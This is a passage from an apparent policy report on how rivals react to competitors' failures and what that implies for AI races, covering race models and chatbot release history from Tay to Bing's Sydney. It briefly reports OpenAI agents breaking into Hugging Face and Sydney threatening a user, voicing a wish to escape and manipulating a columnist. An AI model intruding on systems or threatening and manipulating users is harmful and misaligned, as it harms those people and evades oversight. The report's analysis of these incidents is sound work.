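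However, recalls and launches may share a cause. If demand for heart monitors surges, manufacturers may sell more of them, recall more of them and launch more new models in the same two years. The study's estimate of the effect of recalls would then include some launches that demand caused. Controlling for permanent differences between products does not solve this, because the surge is temporary. Ball and colleagues found that a firm's recent launches did not predict its later recalls, which makes one version of the problem less likely.

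The later version of the study found no evidence that the timing of a submission after a recall predicted the quality of the device. The FDA had to clear each device before a firm could sell it, which limited how much firms could cut corners.

Lawsuits seem to have the opposite effect on rivals. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo linked lawsuits against leading device makers to fewer new products, both from the firms sued and from other firms selling the same category of device. The decline did not spread to other categories, and the number of patents did not fall. They also found that litigation led firms to develop safer devices.

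Rivals in the same industry, under the same regulator, hurry after a recall and hold back after a lawsuit. This is probably because a recall takes a competitor's product out of use, while a lawsuit leads rivals to expect that they may soon be sued over similar products. Neither study tests this comparison directly. Lawyers may also choose to sue in product categories that are already in trouble. Galasso and Luo addressed that problem by using changes in federal law and in public information about injuries, which made lawsuits more or less likely for reasons unrelated to a firm's plans.

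### When customers or suppliers take fright

In October 2009, Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT brain scans, which combine X-rays taken from many angles. The FDA eventually learned of about 385 such patients at six hospitals, which used scanners made by GE Healthcare and Toshiba. FDA investigators concluded that the scanners would not have caused overdoses if the hospitals had used them as specified. But newspapers covered the story for two years, and doctors and patients became more wary of CT scans in general.

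Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, compared patents for radiation safety with patents for other features of the same kinds of machine from 2005 to 2015. After the accidents, safety patents more than doubled relative to the others. Manufacturers also introduced more new radiation-emitting machines than expected from the trend for other medical devices. Doctors ordered fewer high-dose procedures, but hospitals replaced their CT scanners sooner, which increased demand for new equipment.

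Much of the safety work was easy. Within about a year, the industry's trade association had published a standard for software that warns the operator when a dose looks too high. Manufacturers also returned to a method of constructing images that they had long left unused. It allowed much lower doses, but at first it made scans slower and in some respects less clear. Before the accidents, doctors had mainly wanted sharper pictures and faster scans. Once doctors cared more about the dose, manufacturers had a commercial reason to give up some performance for safety.

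This is a single episode, and the safety patents fall into only eight technical categories. The average category in the study had about three patents a year, so a doubling may not represent many inventions. Manufacturers might also have moved engineers to safety from other features, which would make the difference between the two groups larger than the real increase. Galasso and Luo tried other comparison groups and judged the effect of such a shift moderate.

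Fear did much more damage to the medical implant industry. In 1990, Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy after widespread problems with its product. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic and could afford to pay. Other patients sued the suppliers of silicone for breast implants. Implants were a small part of these suppliers' business, and several decided selling to any implant manufacturer was no longer worth the risk.

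Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied heart valves, replacement joints and all other implants except those for the jaw and breast. After 1990, patents for these implants fell by 36% relative to patents for other medical devices. American firms cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. Patients' fears should have affected both groups, so the difference suggests that the loss of supplies caused the decline. In 1998, Congress protected material suppliers from lawsuits over implants they had not designed or made, and patenting recovered four to five years later. The gap is too long to be sure that the law caused the recovery, which Galasso and Luo offer only as an illustration.

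The makers of heart valves were affected because they shared Vitek's suppliers, even though their products did not share its fault. Galasso and Luo suggest that something similar could happen in AI and robotics, where small firms depend on large suppliers and might go bankrupt before paying for the harm they cause. A cloud computing company might respond to a costly lawsuit over one customer's AI agent by refusing to host agents for anyone else. That would slow small developers much more than those with their own data centres.

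### Separating the shared loss from the rivals' gain

A failure can hurt an industry but help some of its firms, so an average across competitors may hide both effects. When Krieger counted all competitors' drug failures together, regardless of disease or mechanism, they appeared to make no difference.

A study of air crashes shows how to separate the two. After a crash, some passengers may fly less, which hurts every airline, while others may switch to another airline, which helps those flying to the same places. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, looked at the share prices of airlines that had not crashed. For each one, they calculated the abnormal return, which is the part of a price change that the movement of the whole stock market doesn't explain. They then related these returns to how much each airline's markets overlapped with those of the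 airline that had crashed:

*abnormal return = a + b × overlap*

The constant *a* is the expected change for an airline with no overlap, which has no customers to win and is exposed only to the general alarm. The slope *b* is how much better an airline with complete overlap does than one with none. If *a* were −1% and *b* were 2%, to use invented numbers, an airline with no overlap would lose 1%, one with half its markets in common would break even, and one with complete overlap would gain 1%. The average change would be zero, even though the crash had affected two of the three. Bosch and colleagues found evidence of both a shared loss and a gain from passengers switching.

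Share prices show what investors expect, and investors can panic. *Sentiment and stock prices* estimates that an aviation disaster takes more than $60 billion off the stock market on average, when the actual loss is no more than $1 billion, and that prices reverse within two days. A brief panic about flying would lower all airlines' share prices and so exaggerate the shared loss. It would distort the difference between close and distant competitors less, so the evidence that rivals gain is probably more reliable than the evidence of a shared loss.

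Research on product recalls has reached mixed conclusions about whether competitors share the damage. *Pharmaceutical Product Recalls* (2017) finds that a drug recall's effect on other firms depends on the type of product and the reason for the recall. Galasso and Luo, reviewing this literature, report that the damage is more likely to spread when customers have only a vague idea of how safe the competing products are. That depends partly on how developed the industry is, how strictly governments regulate it, and whether its firms work in similar ways. On all these counts, AI developers look more likely than airlines to suffer for one another's failures, since few customers can judge whether one company's agents are safer than another's.

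The airline study would be difficult to repeat for AI. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are publicly traded, but they earn most of their money from advertising, so even a large change in the prospects of their AI models might barely move their share prices.

### Competition when nobody has failed

A rival's failure can change how much competition a firm faces, so it helps to know how competition affects the quality of work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies this in structural biology, one of the few fields where haste and quality can be measured so directly. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, then deposit their results in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, which has objective measures of how accurate each structure is.

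In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist who spends longer on a structure produces better work but runs a greater risk that someone else will publish first. The most promising structures attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush those most. In the data, structures with more scientific potential did draw more competition, and scientists finished them faster and less accurately. The estimated cost of improving the low-quality structures since the database opened in 1971 is between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

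Difficulty could also explain the pattern, since important structures may be harder to get right. To test this, Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first. The link between potential, speed and quality was weaker among them, as one would expect if competition was responsible. Some of the link remained, which may reflect some competition among these scientists too.

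The scientists were also racing for less than they thought. In an earlier study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish their own, though the winners received more attention. According to a summary by iSchools, the 877 structural biologists they surveyed greatly overestimated both the chance of losing a race and the penalty for losing. Overestimating the reward for being first can therefore be enough to make people hurry.

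This research doesn't cover accidents, but it suggests that an incident could slow a rival even if the rival learns nothing about safety from it. If one competitor stops, the others run less risk of coming second and can take more time. The device makers in the recall study sped up instead, perhaps because a recall frees up customers for whoever can supply them soonest. An AI developer whose main rival pauses could either take more time or rush to win the rival's customers, and the studies don't show which it would do.

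### Which failures restrain rivals

The drug and recall studies suggest that rivals tend to hold back when a failure reveals a technical flaw their own products share, and tend to benefit when people blame the failure on one firm. Companies dropped drugs that worked like the one that had just failed, while device makers sped up when the fault was in another firm's product.

Even there, the second half of the rule is weak. Drug companies that used a different mechanism from the failed drug were on average no more likely to persist, although they should have benefited from a competitor's departure. They were more likely to persist only in uncrowded markets. A rival may also gain little in the short run if it has no spare capacity. In the airliner cases, Airbus had already sold its production slots for years ahead.

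The CT scanner accidents fit the pattern less well. The machines had no shared defect, and the immediate fault lay with the hospitals, yet the whole industry responded by building more products with better safety features, which is not restraint in any ordinary sense. Implant makers held back because their suppliers had left, and device makers held back after lawsuits against other firms. The air crashes helped some rivals and hurt others.

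Rivals become cautious when they expect the consequences of a failure to reach them too, and this broader rule fits more of these cases. They may expect that because their product shares a technical flaw, but frightened customers, departing suppliers and lawsuits can also hurt a rival whose product has nothing wrong with it. How they show caution depends on their options. A drug company can't redesign a molecule halfway through a trial, so it quits, whereas a scanner manufacturer can add a dose alert and keep selling.

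### Why AI developers may respond differently

The leading AI developers build similar models in similar ways and sell them to the same customers. In Krieger's terms, they share both a market and a technology, and drug companies that shared both reacted most strongly to a rival's failure. If the comparison held, a serious failure at one laboratory would make the others noticeably more likely to drop similar work.

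But drug companies need a regulator's approval. If a competitor's drug turns out to be ineffective or dangerous, a similar drug will probably fail its own trials, and the FDA will not approve it. Abandoning it early saves money the company would otherwise lose. AI developers have mostly decided for themselves whether a fault is serious enough to hold back a model. A rival's incident may persuade a developer that its own model has the same fault without making the model much less likely to reach customers and earn money (*p* in the earlier formula).

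Software is also easier to repair after release. A developer can restrict what an agent can do, or retrain the model, and send the new version to every customer at once. This makes it more tempting to release first and fix later, and makes the CT scanner a better comparison than the failed drug. But scanner manufacturers improved their safety features because hospitals and doctors wanted them, and an AI developer's customers may not care about a danger that falls mainly on other people.

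Drug companies also learn of each other's failures quickly and in a standard form, because they have to register trials in advance and usually announce when they stop developing a drug. AI developers have more freedom over what they disclose and when, so a rival may hear about an incident late or not at all. Even a full account may be hard to interpret. Krieger asks how much competitors can learn from failures in products that combine many technologies, such as driverless cars. An AI agent's misbehaviour might come from its training, its instructions or a badly secured test environment, and a rival can easily decide that it doesn't share the cause. Drug companies with advanced trials of their own ignored rivals' failures at an earlier stage, and an AI laboratory that trusts its own safety tests might likewise ignore a rival's incident.

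Finally, an AI incident can show that a system is powerful, which gives competitors a reason to want one like it, while a drug that fails for lack of effect gives them no such reason. In Krieger's formula, a competitor's failure can raise the value of success, *V*, only by removing a competitor. After an AI incident, *V* could rise even if every competitor stayed in the race.

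## The first models of an AI race, 2016 to 2022

A real incident usually reveals both how dangerous AI is and how capable it is, but a mathematical model lets a researcher vary one and hold the other fixed. Several groups modeled an AI race before there was much of one to observe, and they reached different conclusions about who cuts corners on safety and when.

### Trading safety for speed

Many other models start from the one in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published in *AI & Society* in 2016. Each of *n* teams wants to build the first very powerful AI. A team's capability, *c*, represents how fast it could do so without any precautions. Capabilities are random, with every value between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so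 its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A losing team's lack of precautions does no harm, because the team never finishes its AI.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Between companies, enmity mostly reflects how much the loser misses out on, and it need not involve dislike.

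Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the second-best team is a distance Δ behind the best. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would overtake. If it were any less careful, it would be running extra risk for nothing. So the chance of disaster is

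*1 − Δ/e*

when Δ is smaller than *e*, and zero when Δ is larger. With enmity of 0.6 and a gap of 0.3, the chance is 50%. Raising enmity to 1 makes it 70%, and in a dead heat disaster is certain. Averaging over all the gaps that chance could produce gives an overall risk of

*1 − µ/(e(n + 1))*

as long as *µ* is no larger than *e*. When *µ* is larger, some gaps are wide enough for the leader to be completely safe, and the average gains an extra term, *(µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ)*.

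Risk therefore grows with enmity and the number of teams. It falls as *µ* rises, because a team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, which matters less when capabilities vary widely.

An incident could change more than one variable in this formula. If it drives a firm out of the race, *n* falls and the remaining firms can take more care. If it shows that the prize is bigger than anyone thought, losing becomes worse and *e* rises. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studied a way to lower *e*, in which developers promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, narrowing the gap between winning and losing.

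### When knowing more about rivals is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know no team's capability, even their own. With two teams, enmity of 1 and *µ* = 2, the chance of disaster by their formulas is zero when neither team knows either capability, 33% when each knows only its own and 42% when each knows both.

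A team that knows no team's capability, including its own, has no reason to think that a small cut in safety would change the result, so it has little incentive to cut. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk if it is weak and is careful if it is strong, so a careless team wins only when all the teams happen to be weak, which is fairly unlikely. Once everyone's capability is public, the leader takes more risk whenever the runner-up is close, however strong both of them are. Public knowledge is therefore usually more dangerous than private knowledge, but it is safer when enmity is low and risk-taking counts for more than ability.

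The result matters for incidents because an incident can reveal a firm's capabilities, as the Hugging Face break-in partly did for OpenAI's. In this model, a rival would have less reason to gamble if it learned it was far behind, and more if it learned it was level.

The model also assumes that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added luck, so that a small lead improves a competitor's chances but doesn't guarantee a win. They found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads nearly decide the race. When luck plays a larger part, cutting corners improves a competitor's chances less, and close rivals are the quickest to restore their precautions.

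Emery-Xu and colleagues use the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 as their example of a close race with public information. The American government had given speed a low priority in its satellite programme because it underestimated Soviet progress. It reversed that decision after the launch, and the first American satellite was in orbit about four months later. The researchers chose the case to illustrate their model, so it doesn't test the model, but it does show that a demonstration of power can speed up a rival.

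It is unclear how decisive small leads are in AI. OpenAI's return to the front with GPT-6 Astra suggests that a lead of a few months doesn't yet matter much. Developers who expect AI to start improving itself may believe the next lead will matter more.

### A race run in rounds

Each team in Armstrong's model makes one choice, but in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) two players run a race of *W* steps and choose in each round whether to develop safely or unsafely. A safe player pays a cost and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe player pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, *v*. The faster player takes the larger share of a small income in every round, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize, *B*. An unsafe player may suffer a personal setback that wipes out all its gains. The chance of this rises in proportion to how often the player is unsafe, reaching *p*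 for one that is always unsafe.

The players don't calculate their best move, unlike Armstrong's teams. They belong to a simulated population of 100 in which each player tends to copy whoever is earning more. Some are always safe and some always unsafe. Others start safely and then repeat whatever their opponent did in the previous round. (People took the place of simulated players in a later version of the game, by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.)

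In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than the income along the way. Two safe players share it and each earn *B*/2*W* per step. Two unsafe players finish *v* times sooner, so each earns *v* times as much per step if no setback occurs, or (1 − *p*)*vB*/2*W* on average. Universal safety therefore pays better only if

*p > 1 − 1/v*.

But an unsafe player facing a safe one takes the whole prize, and the safe player gets none of it. Against an opponent who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the unsafe player earns 3*v*(1 − *p*) times as much as a safe one. Safety spreads through the population only if

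*p > 1 − 1/(3v)*.

If cutting corners makes a player 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and earns everyone more, because the prize arrives sooner. Above 78%, safe development spreads. In between, all the players would earn more if everyone were safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway. More players make this worse, since one careless player can take the prize from all the careful ones. With five players, the upper threshold rises to 94%.

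Copying the opponent doesn't help in a short race. A player that starts safely against a careless opponent is behind after the first round and becomes careless too late to win.

Han and colleagues also added a chance that unsafe players are found out and lose that round's income. In a short race this changes neither threshold, even if the punishment lasts several rounds, because the lost income is trivial compared with the prize. By the same reasoning, a developer that believes the decisive prize is close would hardly slow down for an incident that embarrassed it and lost it a few months' sales.

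In long races, where the prize is remote, the income from each round matters most, speed hardly counts, and the risk of being found out deters unsafe play. Players who copy their opponents do well. In the paper's main example, if nobody is ever found out, these players can compete with unsafe players once *p* passes 25%, while players who are always safe need 64%. But *p* must pass 50% before developers earn more when all are safe than when all are unsafe, so between 25% and 50% the population can be more cautious than is good for its earnings. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such a case. However, they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, and the conclusion might not hold if the measure included the public.

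In these games every player is equally likely to meet every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, modelled networks in which a few players compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe development became much less common in almost all the conditions they tested. Giving every player the same number of neighbours made little difference. The few frontier laboratories all compete with one another, so they probably resemble the original game more than the unequal network.

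### Leaders and laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which competitors can wait. Two states are developing a dangerous technology, and each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 that may rise over time. In every period, each state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or hold off. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well. At the third level, a state can deploy without any danger, which gives states a reason to wait.

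The laggard waits if its enmity towards the leader (how much it minds losing) is moderate, or if its technology is too weak to win. If its enmity is high and it has a fair chance of winning, it deploys a technology it barely understands, because the leader will probably reach the safe version first. When such a laggard catches up, it can perform as well as before with more knowledge and less risk, so the danger to both sides falls.

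In Armstrong's model, by contrast, a tie is the most dangerous position. Stafford's competitors can each hope to win safely if they hold on until a later period, when they know more. Armstrong's teams have no such period, so in a close race they can compete only by taking fewer precautions.

A leader that pauses after an incident gives the laggard time to gain ground. On this account, the effect depends on the laggard's starting position. A laggard that had given up may become strong enough to take risks, while one that was already taking risks may catch up and become more cautious. If the leader expects a reckless laggard to cause a disaster, it may deploy early instead of pausing, to end the race before that happens. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a more recent model in which, under some conditions, pausing is rational for the leader while the laggard still prefers to race.

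Stafford and colleagues found that making a technology safer can increase the total danger. In one example, two states have fairly low enmity and one is ahead. If the most powerful version available to each state has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster at each attempt, both deploy it immediately. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard waits and the leader uses a weaker version. Above 20%, both wait, and if the laggard catches up, they use only the weaker version. An improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy their most powerful version immediately instead of waiting. Larger improvements reduce the danger, and so do small ones if the states are already deploying their most powerful versions.

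An incident that raised both sides' estimate from 16% to 21% should instead make them wait. A partial repair could then lead them to stop waiting, much as the service bulletins for the DC-10's cargo door made it seem reasonable to keep flying.

### Two firms and one incident

None of these models includes an incident that survivors learn from. In Armstrong's and Stafford's, a disaster ends the race, and in Han's, a setback ruins the careless player without changing anyone's estimate of the danger. A much simpler game, made for this report with invented numbers, illustrates what happens when that estimate changes.

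Two firms compete for a prize of 100. If both are careful, each has an even chance and expects 50. If only one cuts corners, it wins 80% of the time, but after winning it loses the prize with probability *p*. It expects 80(1 − *p*), and its careful rival expects 20. If both cut corners, each expects 50(1 − *p*).

If its rival is careful, a firm does better by cutting corners when 80(1 − *p*) is more than 50, which means *p* is below 37.5%. If its rival cuts corners, the firm does better by doing the same when 50(1 − *p*) is more than 20, which means *p* is below 60%. So a firm should cut corners whatever its rival does when *p* is below 37.5%, and should always be careful when *p* is above 60%. Between the two, it should match its rival, so it is stable for both firms to be careful or for both to cut corners.

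Suppose both firms put *p* at 20%, and then an incident persuades them that it is 45%. Their situation changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game. Joint caution is now possible but not certain, since two firms that distrust each other will carry on as before.

Suppose firms also learn from the incident that the technology is more powerful than they thought, and a lone corner-cutter would win 90% of the time. The careful rival's expected payoff then drops to 10, and the thresholds rise to 44.4% and 80%. The table gives a firm's expected payoff in each case.

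| Firm's choice and rival's choice | *p* = 20%, lone corner-cutter wins 80% | *p* = 45%, lone corner-cutter wins 80% | *p* = 45%, lone corner-cutter wins 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Firm cuts corners, rival careful | 64 | 44 | 49.5 |
| Firm careful, rival cuts corners | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Both cut corners | 40 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

In practice, the news of power has almost completely cancelled the effect of the news of danger. Joint caution is still stable in the last column, but only just (50 against 49.5), and it would not be stable if the firms had put the danger at 44%. It also requires more trust. A firm with an 80% chance of winning alone should be careful if it is at least 56% sure that its rival will be, but a firm with a 90% chance needs to be more than 97% sure.

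The two firms may also react differently to the same incident. In the 80% case, suppose the firm that had the incident raises its estimate of the danger to 45%, while its rival's estimate stays at 20%. The rival will cut corners whatever the first firm does. Knowing this, the first firm does better to cut corners too, since its expected payoff is 27.5 if it does and 20 if it doesn't. It would stop alone only if it put the danger above 60%, and its rival would then take the lead.

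### What the models leave out

In all these models, only the competitors receive payoffs. Suppose a disaster in the two-firm game also caused the public a loss of 500. With *p* at 20% and both firms cutting corners, the public's expected loss is 100, equal to the entire prize, yet neither threshold changes. This is a hazard externality, the part of the danger from a developer's speed that falls on others and that the developer therefore ignores. Armstrong and Stafford count the harm a disaster does to rivals, but not to bystanders. The *p* that matters to a company is the chance of losing its own gains. The Hugging Face break-in happened to someone else, so it may have changed OpenAI's estimate of that chance much less than its estimate of the danger in general.

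The models also allow for very little learning during the race. Stafford's states learn how to build safer versions, but they always know exactly how risky each version is. Real developers don't know *p*, may draw different conclusions from the same incident, and could use a pause to learn more. They can also watch one another. Armstrong's teams all choose at once, so no team can stop, show its rivals that it has stopped, and wait for them to follow. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers this possibility in a later model of shared disaster.

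These models include governments only as competitors or, in Han's game, as the fixed chance of exposure. No one in them can ground a fleet, order both firms to stop or change the rules after an accident. Even a modest intervention could matter more than the incident itself. If a court would order a winner that cut corners in the original two-firm game to pay 50 after a disaster, the thresholds would fall from 37.5% and 60% to 25% and 40%. Firms that estimated the danger at 45% would then be careful without having to trust each other.

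## Chatbots from withdrawal to rapid release, 2016 to 2023

In the race models, firms take more risks with safety when losing would hurt them more. Chatbot makers shifted in this way in the winter of 2022–23. Until then, they had taken down chatbots that embarrassed them and kept others off the market. By spring, Microsoft was fixing an erratic chatbot while people used it, and Google had released a competing one after two of its own reviewers advised against the release.

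### Tay and Galactica

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter and learned from what they wrote. Users got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it down within a day. The company apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious users. A week after the launch, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during testing and shut it down again.

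Microsoft lost little by withdrawing Tay, because it was a free experiment and no competitor had a popular chatbot that its users might switch to. But Mollman (2023), in *You are irrelevant and doomed*, reports that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was still describing Tay seven years later as the event that had forced the company to work on such problems.

Meta had a similar experience with Galactica, a language model for scientists trained on material including 48 million papers. Meta put a public demonstration online on 15 November 2022 and advertised that it could summarise research and write encyclopedia articles. Scientists found that it also produced fluent nonsense, and Meta removed the demonstration on 17 November (VentureBeat, 2023). This ended easy public access, but The Conversation noted that anyone could still download the model's code.

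Google had avoided this kind of embarrassment by releasing very little. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a syndicated New York Times investigation from April 2023, describes Meena, a chatbot that Google announced in 2020 and then judged too risky to release. Only a small number of outsiders could try its successor, LaMDA.

### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

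OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 13 days after Meta took Galactica down. ChatGPT also stated falsehoods confidently, but within a few months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. It was probably received better partly because Meta had promoted Galactica for scientific work, where an invented reference does damage, while OpenAI offered ChatGPT for conversation about anything and warned users that it made mistakes. Even so, competitors could now see that a chatbot with this defect could succeed with the public.

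Grant and Metz of The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google already had a chatbot that could rival ChatGPT, and its own researchers had developed the underlying technology. It had held the chatbot back partly because toxic or false answers could damage its brand. Google also earned more than 80% of its revenue from advertising, and people who get a direct answer have less reason to click on an ad. Its earlier restraint therefore came partly from commercial interests, not just concern about safety.

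ChatGPT reversed both reasons for holding back. If people could get direct answers elsewhere, Google could no longer protect its advertising by withholding them, and a reputation for caution was worth less if users left. Google had been weighing a likely embarrassment against an uncertain gain. Now it also had to consider losing a search business that brought in $149 billion.

Grant and Metz found that, under the code red, Google reassigned teams to develop and launch AI products in time for a company conference in May. The teams came from research, other departments and Trust and Safety, which was responsible for preventing harm to users. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reported an instruction to add generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other material) within months to every Google service with more than a billion users.

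Google also became willing to accept more risk. In January 2023, Deccan Herald carried a New York Times report on an internal presentation that listed more than 20 planned products. For chatbot search, Google still prioritized accuracy, safety and the removal of misinformation. For other products, it would try to curb hateful, dangerous or misleading output rather than prevent it. Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives, had met to discuss the plans less than two weeks after ChatGPT appeared. According to the investigation in Communications Today, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told the panel to fast-track AI projects because they were now the company's priority, though some executives said they would keep to their safety standards.

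All this happened without new evidence that chatbots had become safer. Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* (31 January 2023) predicted that Google and Meta would give up some restraint to show they had not fallen behind.

### What Microsoft knew from India

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saw GPT-4, OpenAI's next language model, in the summer of 2022 and pushed every product team to adopt AI. One result was a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. Microsoft had been testing a chat feature, code-named Sydney, in India since late 2020 with earlier models.

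On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had become rude. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, noted that the complaint predated even ChatGPT. When Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it replied that nobody would listen and that "You are irrelevant and doomed." Futurism quoted another exchange from the same thread, dated 5 December. Mollman could not confirm that the messages were authentic, but they closely resembled what American users would see in February. A data scientist who found the thread said the Microsoft representative answering it seemed not to know what was happening.

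This was a prototype failure, and Microsoft and OpenAI had a procedure that should have caught it. In 2021 they set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. In a 2023 account of its safety policies, Microsoft cited GPT-4 as an example of a model that had gone through this review.

Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before the board had reviewed the test. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said in a New York Times article by Roose (2024) that he had heard Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval. He said the board then learned of it through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop the wider launch. Microsoft at first denied having used any OpenAI model in India. After the article was published, it confirmed that a small test had "mixed in results from an early version" of what became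 GPT-4, and said the board had approved the test later.

OpenAI's directors may not have known about Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which reported that an employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside after a board meeting and asked whether she had heard about "the breach" in India. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it in many hours of briefings. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* adds, from the same investigation, that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test.

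Two points remain uncertain. Microsoft was also running older models in India, so nobody outside the company can tell whether GPT-4 wrote the messages Gupta received. Kokotajlo is the main source for the claim that the safety board knew of the strange behaviour and let the launch proceed. His account deserves some weight, because Microsoft denied another part of it and then had to admit he was right.

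### Sydney after the launch

Microsoft unveiled the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited group of testers. The company was OpenAI's partner but also competed with it for attention. According to HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency team, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against launching too early. Some Microsoft executives were unhappy that OpenAI had released ChatGPT while they were still building OpenAI's technology into Bing.

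In Microsoft's first official report, *The new Bing & Edge*, the Bing team wrote that testers had given 71% of the AI's answers a thumbs-up. The team also disclosed that the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into an unintended tone in conversations of 15 or more questions. It attributed these problems to long conversations, which confused the model, and to the model's imitation of users' tone.

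On 16 February, The New York Times published a long conversation between the chatbot and Kevin Roose, then the paper's technology columnist. The chatbot's messages gave its name as Sydney, expressed a wish to escape the search engine, declared love for Roose, and claimed that he was unhappily married. Other users had posted hostile replies from the chatbot. The next day, Microsoft limited users of the new Bing and Edge to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, with one question and one reply counting as a turn. It raised the limits almost immediately.

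| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February (launch) | no limit | no limit |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft first raised Bing Chat's session limit after four days, explaining in *The new Bing and Edge* that many testers wanted longer chats back. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) reported the later increases. By the end of March, a conversation could run past the 15 questions at which Microsoft had said the trouble began. When the limit rose to ten turns, Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi credited steady engineering progress in a post reproduced by Digital Trends (2023). The model may well have improved a great deal by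 then, but the higher limits don't prove it, since Microsoft would also have raised them if it had simply become more tolerant of strange replies.

Microsoft kept expanding the service while the limits were in place. Within a week of imposing the first ones, it brought the chatbot to mobile phones and Skype. In mid-March, Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft had opened Bing's chatbot to everyone and that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks. Microsoft had taken Tay offline within a day and never properly brought it back, but Sydney only lost its long conversations for about six weeks and gained far more users during that time.

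Microsoft's managers made a serious argument that the company had to learn from real use, because nobody could predict in a laboratory what millions of people would type. Nadella later defended the launch by saying that developers had to align a model (make it behave as intended) in the world and not in a simulation. Scott told Roose that the chatbot's behaviour in Roose's conversation with it would have been impossible to discover in the lab.

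But Gupta had already described such behaviour on Microsoft's own forum 11 weeks before the launch. The Indian test had worked as public testing should, by producing a complaint from a real user. Either the complaint never reached the people who decided on the launch, or it did and they went ahead. Public testing is a much better safety measure if somebody is responsible for reading the results and can delay a product because of them. Microsoft was then shrinking its Ethics and Society team, which might have helped. It had moved most of the team elsewhere in October, and it laid off the rest in mid-March, although the company's head of responsible AI said that hundreds of other employees were still working on the subject.

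### Bard and the $100 billion mistake

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, the day before Microsoft's event. Olson wrote in *Microsoft, Google risking a lot in chatbot-search race* that this might be the riskiest strategic move Google had made. Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google, according to Neuron Makers' *Code Red*.

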